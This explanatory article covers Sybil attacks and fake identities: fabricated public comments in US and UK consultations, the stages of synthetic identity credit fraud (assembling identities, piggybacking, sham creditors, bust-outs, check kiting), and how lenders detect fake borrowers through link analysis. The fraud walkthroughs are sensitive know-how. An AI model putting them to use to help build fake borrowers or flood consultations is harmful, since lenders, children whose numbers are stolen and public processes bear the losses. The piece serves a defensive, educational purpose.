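# Sybil resistance against AI-fabricated people and histories

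## What a Sybil attack is and what counts as a fake person

In 2017 a 19-year-old college student used automated software to send 7.7 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which was deciding whether to repeal its net neutrality rules. None carried a real person's name or address. The student had combined first names, surnames, street numbers, streets and cities at random, probably with a website that generates fake names, according to the New York Attorney General's report (quoted in Hot Air's *NY Attorney General finds 82% of public comments on net neutrality*, 2021).

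This was a Sybil attack, in which one actor controls many identities in a system that assumes each identity is a separate participant. Petitions, opinion polls, product ratings and online votes all depend on that assumption. It failed in the FCC's case, where the Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, according to findings quoted by CircleID (2021). Sybil resistance is the degree to which a system stops one actor from gaining influence through extra identities. An operator can build it by keeping extra identities out or by ensuring that those that get in give the actor no extra influence.

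### Why distinct identities are hard to prove

The name "Sybil attack" comes from *Sybil*, Flora Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* applied the name to peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers store files or do work for one another without a company coordinating them. These networks rely on redundancy for safety. If five machines hold copies of a file, one bad machine cannot destroy every copy, unless all five are really one machine using five names.

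Douceur's argument starts from the difference between an entity and an identity. An entity is something that actually exists, such as a computer on the network. An identity is the label an entity uses from one message to the next, which may be just a string of digits derived from a cryptographic key. Participants see only messages, each under some identity, and have to work out how many entities sent them.

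His model favors the defender, since every message arrives and nobody can jam the network or break the cryptography. Even so, without a trusted authority, a participant can learn about newcomers only by testing them (direct validation) or by accepting the word of identities that have already passed (indirect validation).

In direct validation, a tester sets a task that one entity could not do alone under two names. The tester might send each identity a puzzle that only trial and error can solve and allow a minute for the answer. Another test sends each identity a large block of unique data to store, then asks for random excerpts. A third accepts only replies that arrive within a short window, assuming that one connection can carry only a limited number in that time.

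The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to solve, or honest participants drop out. An attacker with ρ times the resources of that computer can therefore solve ρ puzzles in the same time and present ρ identities (rounded down to a whole number). With a hundred times the resources, the attacker can pass as a hundred participants even when the test works as designed.

The tests also have to run for everyone at once. If newcomers can arrive one after another, an attacker can solve one puzzle, then reuse the same computer to solve the next under a new name, without limit. Storage is a partial exception because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data for as long as the identity exists, but this requires honest participants to keep most of their disk space filled with test data.

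Everyday versions of these tests have the same weakness. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in their survey *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, discuss limits based on internet addresses, which work only while addresses in many places are hard to get. An attacker who controls a botnet, a large collection of hijacked computers, has plenty of them. They also describe attackers who copy a site's CAPTCHA puzzles onto their own websites, where unsuspecting visitors solve them. In their account, resource tests make the attack harder but do not eliminate it.

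Vouching, in which members sponsor newcomers they know, can fail to stop a Sybil attack. If admission requires three vouchers, three colluding participants, or a single one with four times the minimum resources, can get three identities accepted by direct test. Those three identities can then vouch for any number of others.

An attacker can create many identities even when every voucher comes from an honest participant. Suppose a system requires ten vouchers per identity and has 1,000 honest participants, who each test newcomers on their own schedule. An attacker with the weakest computer allowed passes ten participants' tests as Anna, then passes the next ten participants' tests as Ben. After a hundred rounds, the attacker has a hundred identities, each vouched for by ten honest participants. In general, with |C| honest participants and a threshold of q vouchers, the attacker can present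 |C|/q identities, rounded down.

Each extra identity gives an attacker more weight in the system. According to Douceur, if a system can tolerate a fraction φ of its identities being bad, and each bad entity can present g identities, the system can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of bad entities. For example, if a network is designed to survive 10 percent bad identities and each attacker can present a hundred, the network is in danger once about one entity in a thousand is bad.

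A system could do without an authority only if its participants had nearly identical resources, everyone tested everyone else at the same time, and each identity needed more vouchers than there were bad participants in the whole system. Douceur held that no large system could meet these conditions. Such a system therefore needs a "logically central" authority, one source that everyone trusts to confirm that each identity belongs to a different entity.

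Such an authority can be easy to overlook. Some of the networks Douceur examined identified machines by their internet addresses, and so implicitly relied on the organisation that allocates addresses. He warned that a change made for unrelated reasons, such as a proposed privacy feature of IPv6, the newer addressing scheme, could remove the protection. Similarly, if a consultation accepts one response per phone number, its protection depends on how freely phone companies hand out numbers.

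### What the result leaves open

Douceur showed that an authority is necessary, but not that having one is enough. The authority's staff still have to find out whether an applicant already holds a certificate under another name, which requires something to check against. Mohaisen and Kim call central certification potentially the only method that can eliminate the attack, but add that the necessary credentials are very hard to obtain in many settings. Official numbers and national records are not enough either, as American lenders learned from synthetic identity fraud, in which criminals borrow in the names of people who do not exist.

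Defenders benefit because a rich attacker can own a thousand computers but has only one body, which can be in only one place at a time. Douceur notes that existing ways to establish people's identities online generally depend on some direct interaction in the physical world. Some designs for personhood credentials (digital proofs that the holder is a real person, limited to one per person per issuer) also rely on this physical limit.

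Douceur's result leaves open whether a fake does damage, which depends on what the system does with its identities. He allows that some systems may be able to tolerate the attacker's extra influence. Mohaisen and Kim observe that in recommendation systems only about 1 percent of honest users vote on even a very popular item, so an attacker with slightly more fake accounts than that can outvote them all. Tor hides who is communicating with whom by relaying traffic through several computers, and controlling two relays on one route can be enough to expose both ends.

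US federal rulemaking is, in principle, more tolerant of fake people. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The Act focuses on the substance of the distinct arguments. On that reading, a thousand fake people who repeat one argument should add nothing to it.

Reporters and politicians do count comments, however. Until September 2026, the form on regulations.gov, the government's comment website, asked anyone who attached a file with comments from several people how many people it represented. The site added the answer, up to 999,999, to the total it displayed publicly. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe trying this on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, where the total went from 310 to over a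 million by the next day. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules when the true count was a little over 164,000. Using the loophole did not strictly require a Sybil attack, since nobody had to invent an identity, and a search for fake names would not have detected it.

### Four questions that people confuse

Complaints about "bots" or "fake comments" tend to mix up four different questions:

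- Is this a human?
- Is it a distinct human, who has not already taken part under another identity?
- Is it the human it names?
- Did AI write the text?

One human can pose as several participants. Moderators at BikePortland (2024), a cycling news site in Oregon, held back a comment from a user called HappyGuy. Another comment then came from the same internet address under the name "Priscilla". HappyGuy commented again from a second address, which led the moderators to a "Margo J" and, through a third address, to at least three more names. None of the comments was offensive, and a CAPTCHA would have let them all through because a person was apparently typing them.

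A name can belong to a distinct, real person who had nothing to do with the submission. The student's invented names made up less than half of the fakes in the FCC case. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reported that a campaign on the opposite side of the issue, paid for by the broadband industry, submitted around 8.5 million other comments under real people's names. One of those names was Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years before the comment arrived, according to the part of the Attorney General's report reproduced in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*. Many of the fake comments would have passed a check that their names belonged to real people. The practice has continued. In August 2026, Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg examination of nearly 12,000 comments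 in favour of a US retirement-savings rule, some of them in the names of dead people.

The opposite combination is common and mostly harmless. Someone who reviews restaurants from one account under a nickname is a distinct human who doesn't use a legal name. An operator who insists on real names will lose that reviewer and may still admit accounts like Mr Langsam's.

AI-written text is no reason to think that the sender is fake, though it is what misleads people most. A senior caseworker for a British Labour MP estimates that half the emails the office receives involve AI in some form, according to *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the strain on British public bodies. The caseworker finds these messages more tiring to deal with, but they can still come from real constituents.

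A fake submission need not contain any writing. In 2023 the UK health department ran a consultation on smoking and youth vaping and flagged 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. Every flagged response consisted only of multiple-choice answers, so a detector of AI prose would have had no text to analyse. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), which summarises a *Tobacco Control* study of the episode, reports that all but two of the flagged responses answered just three questions, and that over 99.9 percent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The researchers could not verify the department's flagging or say who was responsible. Still, it is hard to explain how 90,000 people acting separately would give such uniform answers.

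Even before chatbots, a comment's wording was a poor guide to whether its author was real. Fortune (2017) reported that the data scientist Jeff Kao had found more than 17 million duplicates or near-duplicates among the FCC comments. Many came from legitimate campaigns, in which real people send a text that an organisation has drafted. The comments that Kao judged to be fake varied more, because software had swapped phrases in a template. An agency that discarded identical comments and kept varied ones would therefore have excluded many real people and counted fake ones.

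In Sybil resistance, a *fake person* is an identity presented as a distinct human being when no separate human stands behind it. The student's 7.7 million commenters, HappyGuy's extra selves and the "Kenneth Langsam" of 2017 were all fake persons, the last because the real Kenneth Langsam took no part. An *AI-assisted person* is not a fake person but a real, distinct human who uses AI to write or file. A constituent who asks a chatbot to draft and submit a complaint is still one person with one complaint. If the same constituent has the chatbot submit forty complaints under forty names, thirty-nine of those identities are fake persons, regardless of how well the complaints are written.

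AI removes clues that defenders have relied on. The security writer Bruce Schneier observed in Schneier on Security (2021) that investigators caught the FCC fakes because the attack was relatively crude, and that AI was making it possible to produce genuine-seeming comments in bulk. In July 2026, comments supporting a US rule that would require transgender gun buyers to list their sex assigned at birth on purchase forms went from rare to a majority in three days. An investigation in The Advocate's *Trump’s proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* (2026) found signs of machine generation in 96 percent of the supportive comments. Real supporters who used AI to help write their comments could have produced the same signs. The comments' sudden arrival is better evidence of a single campaign, though a campaign can also include real people.

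Operators have to sort out such cases in public consultations and opinion surveys, in online reviews, ratings and account reputations, and in the human judgments that AI developers collect to train and rank their models. In all three settings, they are counting people they cannot see. American lenders have had the same difficulty with borrowers, and have lost money whenever they got it wrong.

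## How criminals built fake borrowers through the credit-file system

A card company usually decides on an application without meeting the applicant. It relies on a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' reports about their customers and sells them to other lenders. The first American bureaus, in the late 1800s, kept lists of people who had not repaid local merchants. Three national companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, came to dominate the business. By 2012 each had files on more than 200 million adults and received monthly updates on over 1.3 billion accounts, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012).

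A credit file is the record a bureau keeps on one person. It starts with identifying details, typically names, addresses, date of birth and Social Security number. It then lists the person's accounts, with their limits, balances, opening dates and payment histories, followed by any debts in collection and public records such as bankruptcies. The file also lists inquiries, which are requests by businesses to see it. It does not include income or assets. Software uses the file to calculate a credit score, which most commonly ranks people by how likely they are to fall 90 days behind on a new loan within two years.

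The bureaus work out whom each report concerns by comparing names, addresses, birth dates and numbers, rather than starting from a register of the population. The CFPB points out that they have no objective outside source to check these details against. They reject reports that contradict themselves, such as one showing a balance above the account's limit, but do not contact borrowers to ask whether an account is theirs.

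As a result, files do not match people one to one. A woman who changes her name when she marries may have two files until the bureau connects them. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024) notes that there are often more credit records than adults. A bureau therefore has innocent reasons to expect new files for people it cannot match to existing ones, and criminals learned to create such files on purpose.

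### Inventing the borrower

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes five stages in which criminals built fake borrowers, beginning with assembling an identity. A fabricated identity contains no real person's data. A manipulated identity uses real data with slight changes, such as a real Social Security number with one digit altered. A compiled identity mixes real and invented data, such as a child's real Social Security number with a made-up name and birth date.

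A lender that checks only whether a Social Security number exists may catch a fabricated identity, but it will accept a compiled one, because the number is genuine. To catch a compiled identity, the lender has to ask the Social Security Administration whether the name, birth date and number belong together. The government created the numbers in 1936 only to track earnings and benefits. Lenders came to treat knowing a number as evidence of being its holder, although by 2019 criminals could buy one online for about a dollar.

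The Federal Reserve's *Payment Default Scheme*, part of a training kit for lenders, describes a fictional fraudster who plans to move to San Diego in about five years and wants somebody else to pay for her furniture and clothes. She buys a child's Social Security number and attaches it to "Shanna Roberts", a name combining her best friend's first name and an actress's surname. She makes Shanna a woman in her early twenties because a lender would not be surprised that someone so young had never borrowed.

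Shanna gets an email address, a post office box and a mobile phone. Her creator uses a real address to set up utilities and opens social media accounts that present her as a keen triathlete and an executive at a company that does not exist. Each detail makes the others more believable, but they all come from the same person, so a lender that checks the phone number against the utility account is only comparing two pieces of information the fraudster supplied.

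### How a refusal created a file

In the second stage, the criminal applies for credit under the new identity. The lender asks one or more credit bureaus for the applicant's history and usually rejects the application because there is none. But the inquiry causes the bureau to open a file on the applicant, which the next lender may take as a sign that she exists.

Equifax's paper on the fraud follows an invented applicant called Helen Day. Equifax says the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that governs the bureaus, requires an inquiry to generate a profile even when the lender refuses the application. The CFPB describes a related duty to list in each file the businesses that have recently consulted it. Such a list is good evidence that a lender asked about Helen Day, but not that she exists, because the lender knew only what the applicant had typed.

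Economists who use credit files to count people are more careful with files that contain only inquiries. Gibbs and colleagues generally advise leaving these files out, because they are often fragments of another person's record.

The bureaus also presumed that the first person to use a Social Security number for credit was its rightful holder. Anyone who later applied with the same number had to prove their identity, even if the government had issued the number to them. A fraudster who used a five-year-old's number could expect to apply for credit more than a decade before the child did.

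### Getting the first approval

In the third stage, the fraudster applies to one lender after another until one agrees. The first to agree is sometimes a company that specialises in risky borrowers. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company that the Federal Reserve cites, estimated that more than half of these fraudsters applied online. Others went to a branch with false papers.

A lender that gives a doubtful applicant a small loan at a high interest rate may be acting sensibly for itself. But it then reports the account to the bureaus, where more cautious lenders see it. The file accurately shows them how the customer has behaved with other lenders, but they also take it as a sign that somebody established who the customer was, when perhaps nobody had. Vouching had the same weakness in the peer-to-peer networks that Douceur studied.

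### Cultivating a history and borrowing one

During the fourth stage, which can last months or years, the fraudster uses credit responsibly. Shanna's creator opens three ordinary credit cards and four store cards within a year, most with limits of about $5,000. The creator puts money into a bank account in Shanna's name and pays every bill on time. After four years, most of the limits have risen to around $35,000.

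Lenders raised limits for such customers because past repayment usually predicts future repayment. This holds for real people partly because a default damages their credit for years. Shanna's creator plans to abandon the identity, so a ruined credit score won't hurt her, and she can keep repaying for only as long as it suits her. She also loses little by repaying, since the payments cover things she bought and kept.

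Criminals can also prepare identities before they know what they will use them for. In another of the Federal Reserve's training examples, an investigation into fraud against an emergency loan programme uncovers hundreds of suspicious accounts opened in the names of people in prison. The Federal Reserve uses the example to illustrate how fraudsters groom these "sleeper" identities and keep them until an opportunity arises. The accounts can therefore be older than the programme they are used to defraud, so a rule that admits only accounts opened before the programme was announced would let them in.

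A fraudster can give a synthetic identity a credit history faster by piggybacking on someone else's credit card account. Cardholders can add an authorized user, such as a partner, who may spend on the account but has no legal duty to repay. The card company reports the account to the credit bureaus for both people, so the new user's file shows some of the account's history. A fraudster pays a stranger with a good record to add the synthetic identity, sometimes only briefly.

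The designers of credit scores could not easily screen out the paid strangers. As Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain in *Credit Where None Is Due?*, federal rules require lenders to report and consider accounts shared by spouses, but lenders generally report every authorized user without indicating which ones are spouses. Having an authorized user is also common and not suspicious in itself. About 35 percent of cardholders have at least one, according to Federal Reserve research cited by Money magazine. The method distorts scores even when everyone involved is real and honest. Money also reports a study of young adults, typically added to cards by family members, whose scores rose by 22 to 42 points. The researchers concluded that the borrowed histories made them look like better credit risks than they were.

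ID Analytics estimated that nearly 50 percent of synthetic identities used piggybacking to build credit. The company could count only identities it had recognised as synthetic, so the share among those it missed may be higher or lower.

The account holder who lends the credit history can be fake. Once a synthetic identity has a good record, its creator can add newer identities to its cards. Criminals also set up fictitious businesses that extend credit to the identities and report the debts as repaid. The group then no longer needs an honest person to vouch for anyone, and each successful identity makes the next one easier to establish.

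### The bust-out

In the last stage the fraudster borrows to the limit and disappears, which lenders call a bust-out. The Federal Reserve's *What's Hiding in Your Portfolio* gives the example of a card applicant with a credit score of 750, a reported income of $125,000 and a 20-year account history. The 20-year-old account belonged to somebody else, and the applicant was only an authorized user on it. The lender approved a limit of $20,000.

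A fake borrower's account went three years without a missed payment, and the lender rewarded this reliability by doubling the credit limit from $20,000 to $40,000. The fraudster behind the account then spent the full $40,000 and repaid nothing, twice what he could have taken on the first day. The lender recorded the loss as an ordinary bad debt and never reported a fraud.

A fraudster can also spend the same limit twice. The Federal Reserve's *How Fraudsters Increase Their Payouts* gives a separate example in which the limit stays at $15,000. After about a year of full payments, the fraudster spends $15,000 in a month and pays it off with an online check. The lender restores the full limit within a day, before the check has cleared, and the fraudster spends another $15,000. Two days later the check fails, and the lender is owed $30,000. This does not require a synthetic identity, but lenders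 are more likely to trust a customer with a spotless record.

Shanna's creator uses both methods. The limit on a typical card has grown from $5,000 to $35,000, and with a bounced check she gets about $70,000 out of it, 14 times the original limit.

After running up debts under a fake identity, some fraudsters report that a thief made the charges and ask for the debts to be removed from the credit file. Procedures meant for real victims of identity theft can repair the fake borrower's credit this way, so the identity may be usable again.

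### Why no victim complained

In ordinary identity theft, a criminal borrows in a real person's name. That person soon gets a bill or a debt collector's call and complains, which is how lenders discover much of the fraud. Shanna's bills go to her post office box, and the child whose number she uses has a different name and address and no reason to look at a credit report before turning 18.

The Federal Reserve's *When Payments Fraud Wears a 'New Face'* names elderly, homeless and imprisoned people as other likely targets, because they too seldom apply for credit. Panelists at a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) meeting of 14 specialists, reported in *Highlights of a Forum* (2017), said that institutions still tended to use traditional methods such as waiting for victims to report the crime. But a synthetic identity may have no victim to report it, for example when the identity is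 wholly fabricated and uses no real person's number.

Lenders often did not complain because they did not know they had been defrauded. A fake borrower who pays for three years and then stops looks much like a real one who has lost a job. Investigating a defaulted account costs money and is unlikely to recover any, so some lenders write off the debt. The fraudster can then reuse the identity or its parts, since nobody has marked them as false.

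Synthetic identity fraud still has victims. In the Shanna example, the child discovers the debts 13 years later and needs three years to clear his record. The Boston Fed's *A victimless crime?* also counts the people and businesses who struggled through the pandemic while fraudsters used synthetic identities to obtain millions in loans that could have gone to them. These victims could not have known that a fake applicant had taken their place.

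### The 2013 prosecution

The best-documented large case became public in February 2013, when federal agents arrested 13 people and prosecutors charged 18. In *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, described a ring that had created more than 7,000 false identities and obtained over 25,000 credit cards. The ring used more than 1,800 mailing addresses, including houses, apartments and post office boxes. Confirmed losses exceeded $200 million, and prosecutors said the final figure might be higher.

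These totals average between three and four cards per identity, nearly four identities per address and about $29,000 in losses per identity. No single borrower looked extraordinary. Seeing the scale of the fraud required linking the borrowers to one another, but each lender saw only its own customers.

Prosecutors summarised the method as "make up", "pump up" and "run up". Members invented an identity and opened a file for it, improved its credit with false information, and then took out loans they did not repay. According to the Federal Reserve's later summary, they combined fake personal details with Social Security numbers the government had not yet issued. They placed classified ads offering to pay cardholders who would add an authorized user. They also built credit slowly on some cards, with small purchases and regular payments.

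The ring set up "dozens" of sham companies, according to prosecutors; the Federal Reserve puts the number at 80. The companies did little or no real business, but they had card terminals, so members could charge fraudulent cards for sales that never happened and collect the money from the card company. When payment processors closed a terminal for fraud, the ring set up another company and applied for a new terminal. Several jewelry stores in the Jersey City area also ran sham sales and shared the proceeds.

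The same companies posed as creditors and reported to the credit bureaus that the invented people had borrowed and repaid. They backdated accounts so that new identities looked like long-standing customers. Some members of the ring sold these false credit lines to other members. A lender reading one of these files would have seen a good payment history with several businesses, without knowing that the same group had invented both the customer and the businesses.

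The bureaus had a defense against false reporters. According to a CFPB description published two months before the arrests, they inspected a new company's premises, phone number, website and business licence, and generally required it to report at least 100 to 200 active accounts a month. That minimum keeps out a lone fraudster, but a ring with 7,000 invented customers could meet it many times over. The inspections could confirm that a company had an office and a licence, but not that it had customers.

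The February charges against 18 people were only allegations, but most defendants later pleaded guilty, and prosecutors dropped the charges in a few instances, according to the Federal Reserve's summary. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, announced in *Leader Of International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam Pleads Guilty* that Tahir Lodhi, a leader of the ring, had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud. That September the U.S. Department of Justice (2013) announced a 25-count indictment against ten people, nine of them from the original 18, and said many of the others had already pleaded guilty. Babar Qureshi, one of the original 18, later pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received a sentence of more than three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

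### What AI changed in 2025 and 2026

The New Jersey ring did all this without generative AI. By June 2026, the trade publication PYMNTS was warning in *AI Fraudsters Are Building the Perfect Fake Borrower* (2026) about fraudsters who combine deepfake video, cloned voices, invented employment records and AI-generated financial behavior in one persona. The persona passes a lender's automated checks and disappears once the loan arrives. PYMNTS accepts that synthetic identities are old but argues that AI has changed their scale, speed and realism.

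This is a general warning, and companies that sell fraud detection also have a commercial reason to give warnings like it. It does not establish how many such borrowers got loans or how much they borrowed. The New Jersey case is much stronger evidence about the older method, because investigators counted the identities, cards and losses, and a leader confessed. To document an AI-made borrower equally well, someone would have to show that the person did not exist, that software generated the documents or the face, and that the lender relied on them. Lenders that write off bad debts without investigating will not find out whether the borrower existed.

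PYMNTS also argues that fraud software looks for anomalies, while AI-made borrowers resemble perfect customers. Lenders faced this problem long before AI. The cardholder in the Federal Reserve's $40,000 example looked like a perfect customer for three years just by paying the bills.

The raw materials were also cheap before AI. In 2019, Experian listed the price of a driver's license on criminal markets as $20, and the price of a bundle with a name, Social Security number and account numbers as $30. Generated documents can therefore save a fraudster only a little money per identity. But AI plausibly lets fraudsters create a different face and a consistent set of papers for each of thousands of applicants, and get past checks that ask the applicant to appear on video or speak on the phone.

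AI does much less to shorten the cultivation stage. Software can produce a convincing bank statement in seconds, but it cannot by itself put four years of payments into a bureau's file. The fraudster still needs time, a cardholder willing to sell a place on an account, or a company that will send the bureau false reports. AI-generated material is therefore most dangerous to lenders that approve loans within minutes based on documents, images and recordings the applicant supplies.

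## How lenders detect synthetic borrowers

American lenders already had fraud-detection software when synthetic identities spread, but it missed most of them. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) cites an ID Analytics estimate that models built to catch ordinary identity theft failed to flag 85 to 95 percent of probable synthetic applicants. The estimate covers only applicants the company considered probably synthetic, so it leaves out fakes that nobody recognised and may include some real people. ID Analytics was also in the business of fraud detection, which gave it a commercial interest in the result. But even if the true figure were 20 points lower, the older models would still have missed most of the fakes.

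Those fraud models were designed to catch people who borrow in a real person's name. These thieves have to spend quickly, before the victim sees a statement. Software can learn to recognise that haste, and lenders later learn from victims' complaints which accounts were fraudulent. A patiently cultivated synthetic identity shows no such haste, and no victim comes forward to report it.

### Signs of an invented borrower

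Lenders therefore began to check whether applicants had the records that a real person usually accumulates. They have to compare the length of a credit file with the applicant's age. The Federal Reserve gives the example of a 40-year-old with a six-month file, which is unusual because most people that age have borrowed before. The same file would look normal for a 20-year-old, which is why Shanna Roberts's creator made her so young.

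Where an identity first appears also matters. Real people usually appear in other records, such as a birth record or a driver's license, before they apply for credit. Synthetic identities are more likely to appear first in a credit bureau, since a loan application often creates their file. LexisNexis, a data company, found that the number of new identities first reported by a credit bureau rose sharply after 2011, and by 800 percent in 2015. The total number of new identities, from births and immigration, stayed fairly constant. The Federal Reserve treats this as a possible sign of more synthetic identities, but the LexisNexis count also includes any real person whose first record was a credit application.

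Until 2011, the first three digits of a Social Security number indicated a geographical area and the rest followed a predictable order, so a lender could judge whether a number suited the applicant's age and background. The Social Security Administration then began assigning numbers at random, which removed that check but created a cruder one. An adult born in the United States would normally have received a number long before 2011, so a newer number is a reason to examine the application more closely.

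According to FF News' *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data*, TransUnion found that 30 to 50 percent of synthetic identities had no known relatives and no vehicle registration. Identities that fit this pattern were up to seven times more likely to be synthetic, but at least half of the synthetic identities did not fit it. TransUnion also reported that none of them had an open bankruptcy, but most real applicants don't have one either, so this does little to distinguish the two. Steve Yin, the company's head of fraud, said that such attributes alone cannot confirm that someone is genuine.

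Records are more convincing when different organisations made them at different times. The Federal Reserve's *Identifying a Synthetic at Account Opening* suggests checking whether an applicant's old student loan, previous addresses and current phone number are consistent across sources. Public records may show that a supposed home is an office building. Fraudsters also reuse names, birth dates and Social Security numbers in new combinations, so a lender can compare each application with details from known frauds and with its own customer list. The lender should be suspicious if an applicant's number already belongs to a customer with another name. It can also use eCBSV, the Social Security Administration's electronic verification service, to check whether the name, birth date and number match official records.

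Lenders can detect a group of synthetic borrowers by comparing the authorized users on a card, even if each user might look unremarkable on a separate application. A card with two or three authorized users usually belongs to a family, but if the users share neither a surname nor a city, the cardholder may be selling places on the account. The Federal Reserve mentions cards with dozens of authorized users, a possible sign that synthetic identities are using one another's credit history.

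### Link analysis

Link analysis finds groups of identities that share details such as addresses, devices, phone numbers and accounts. In this invented example, a lender receives the six applications below in 2026. Each applicant gives a different Social Security number and has a credit score good enough for a low-limit credit card.

| Applicant | Age | Address | Phone ending | Device | Credit file began |
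|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | 23 | 12 Oak Street | 0141 | A | March 2025 |
| Brian Holt | 24 | 80 Mill Road | 0141 | B | April 2025 |
| Carla Webb | 22 | 80 Mill Road | 0177 | C | March 2025 |
| David Stone | 23 | 5 Park Avenue | 0190 | C | April 2025 |
| Emma Lane | 26 | 9 Hill Street | 0123 | D | June 2021 |
| Frank Lane | 58 | 9 Hill Street | 0166 | D | May 1990 |

A clerk who read the applications from Ana, Brian, Carla and David one at a time would probably approve all four. Their credit files are short, but so are those of many people in their early twenties.

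To look for links between applicants, the lender first lists the details each one used. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) describes this as a graph with people on one side, details on the other, and a line from each person to each detail they used. The number of people linked to a detail is its fan-out. In the example, no phone, address or device has a fan-out above two, so a rule that flagged any detail used by three or more applicants would find nothing.

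The lender then connects any two people who share at least one detail. Ana and Brian share a phone number, Brian and Carla share an address, and Carla and David share a device. Ana and David share no details, but a chain of links joins them. The four form a connected component, a set in which following links can take you from any member to any other. Emma and Frank form another.

The lender has to look at what the members of a group have in common, because being in a group is not suspicious in itself. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) describes a system that automates this by regularly searching for connected components among accounts and calculating summary statistics for each. Emma and Frank are probably a parent and child using the family computer, since they share a surname, are 32 years apart in age, and have credit files that began decades apart. The other four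 have different surnames and three addresses between them, yet their credit files all began within two months of each other.

Every link could have an innocent explanation. Brian and Carla may be roommates, the phone company may have given Ana's old number to Brian, and David may have borrowed Carla's laptop. But all of these would have to be true at once, and the similar dates would have to be a coincidence. The lender therefore has enough reason to ask the four for more evidence, but not enough to conclude that they are fake. The Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) places link analysis after the basic identity checks and before the lender verifies further details.

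Link analysis can connect people who have nothing to do with each other. An apartment building's address or a college's internet connection might link hundreds of strangers, so the lender has to give less weight to details that many people naturally share.

Link analysis can also miss a careful ring. If the fraudster had bought a separate phone and device for each identity and rented four addresses, the lender would have found no links. *Identifying Linked Fraudulent Activities Using GraphConvolution Network* (2021) makes this criticism of methods that depend on shared devices or cookies (small files that websites use to recognize a browser). It proposes a type of neural network that can also use similarities in behavior, which may remain when a fraudster creates accounts in bulk with a script. Even simple link analysis makes fraud more expensive, though, because a ring has to pay for separate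 equipment and addresses to avoid it.

A lender can find links only in its own data, and this limit hid the scale of the New Jersey ring. Companies that serve many banks can search across all of them, and one told the Federal Reserve that it looked for links to known synthetic accounts at hundreds of institutions. Banks were often reluctant to share such information themselves because they worried about privacy and helping competitors, and some were unsure which kinds of sharing the law protected.

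### After the account is open

The Federal Reserve advises lenders to catch synthetic identities before they become customers, because their behavior afterwards does little to distinguish them from real people. TransUnion estimated that lenders had, on average, charged off (given up on collecting) less than 30 percent of the likely synthetic accounts in a portfolio. The Federal Reserve infers that the rest were temporarily behaving like normal customers. Some may have been real customers, since TransUnion counted *likely* synthetic identities and a real person flagged by mistake would probably keep paying.

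A lender's own marketing software can make matters worse by selecting people with high credit scores, as it may send a synthetic customer a pre-approved offer for another account. Synthetic identities often hold several accounts at one institution, perhaps a credit card, a car loan and a line of credit. They tend to default on all of them at about the same time, so the lender has little time to act once payments stop. If the card department catches a synthetic borrower but does not tell the loan department, the lender can lose money to that borrower a second time.

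TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* recommends monitoring accounts for as long as they are open. It lists signs that a bust-out has begun, including sudden heavy use of several credit lines, falling payments and a rush of new accounts. A real person who has just lost a job might show all three signs. The fraudster may also have spent much of the money by the time they appear.

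### Why the label on a loss matters

A detection model typically learns from past accounts labelled as fraudulent or genuine. If a lender records a fake borrower's default as an ordinary bad debt, the model learns nothing about fakes from it and may even learn that similar accounts belong to real people who ran out of money.

Lenders have few examples of synthetic borrowers to learn from. SentiLink, a software company, reported finding synthetic identities in 0.3 to 0.6 percent of new accounts. Coalesce, an AI company, estimated that synthetic identities accounted for less than 1 percent of loans but slightly more than 20 percent of losses. The Federal Reserve warns that both companies used data from smaller institutions, which may not represent the industry.

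A correct label is useful even without a model, because the lender can search for other accounts with the same details. Suppose the lender in the example approves all six applications, Carla defaults, and an investigator finds that she does not exist. The lender can then check Brian and David, who are directly linked to her, and Ana, who is linked to Brian. If it records only a bad debt, it has no reason to check any of them. The bureaus also delete an ordinary default after seven years, and the fraudster can then try to use the identity again.

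To label a loss correctly, a lender has to find out whether the borrower was real. Often the first clue that a borrower was fake is that the collections team cannot find anyone, although real debtors also move and change their phone numbers. A lender that stops there to save money may miss other fake accounts that an investigation would expose.

Mistaking fraud losses for ordinary defaults can hurt honest borrowers as well. In a presentation on Canadian card customers with middling credit scores, TransUnion (2025) linked a rise in missed payments to lenders' pursuit of people with less than two years of credit history. It thought fraudsters, not honest newcomers, were probably responsible. TransUnion sells a product meant to separate the two groups, so it has an interest in that explanation. If TransUnion is right, lenders that make this mistake will conclude that newcomers are bad risks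 and turn away real ones.

Fraudsters can also remove the evidence through credit washing, which means filing false identity-theft claims to get bad debts taken off a credit file. TransUnion reports that 12.5 percent of accounts opened after such a removal were charged off early, compared with 3.7 percent of similar accounts. A recent removal is a useful warning but a poor reason to refuse someone, because seven in eight of those accounts were not charged off early, and some of the people behind them were presumably real victims of identity theft.

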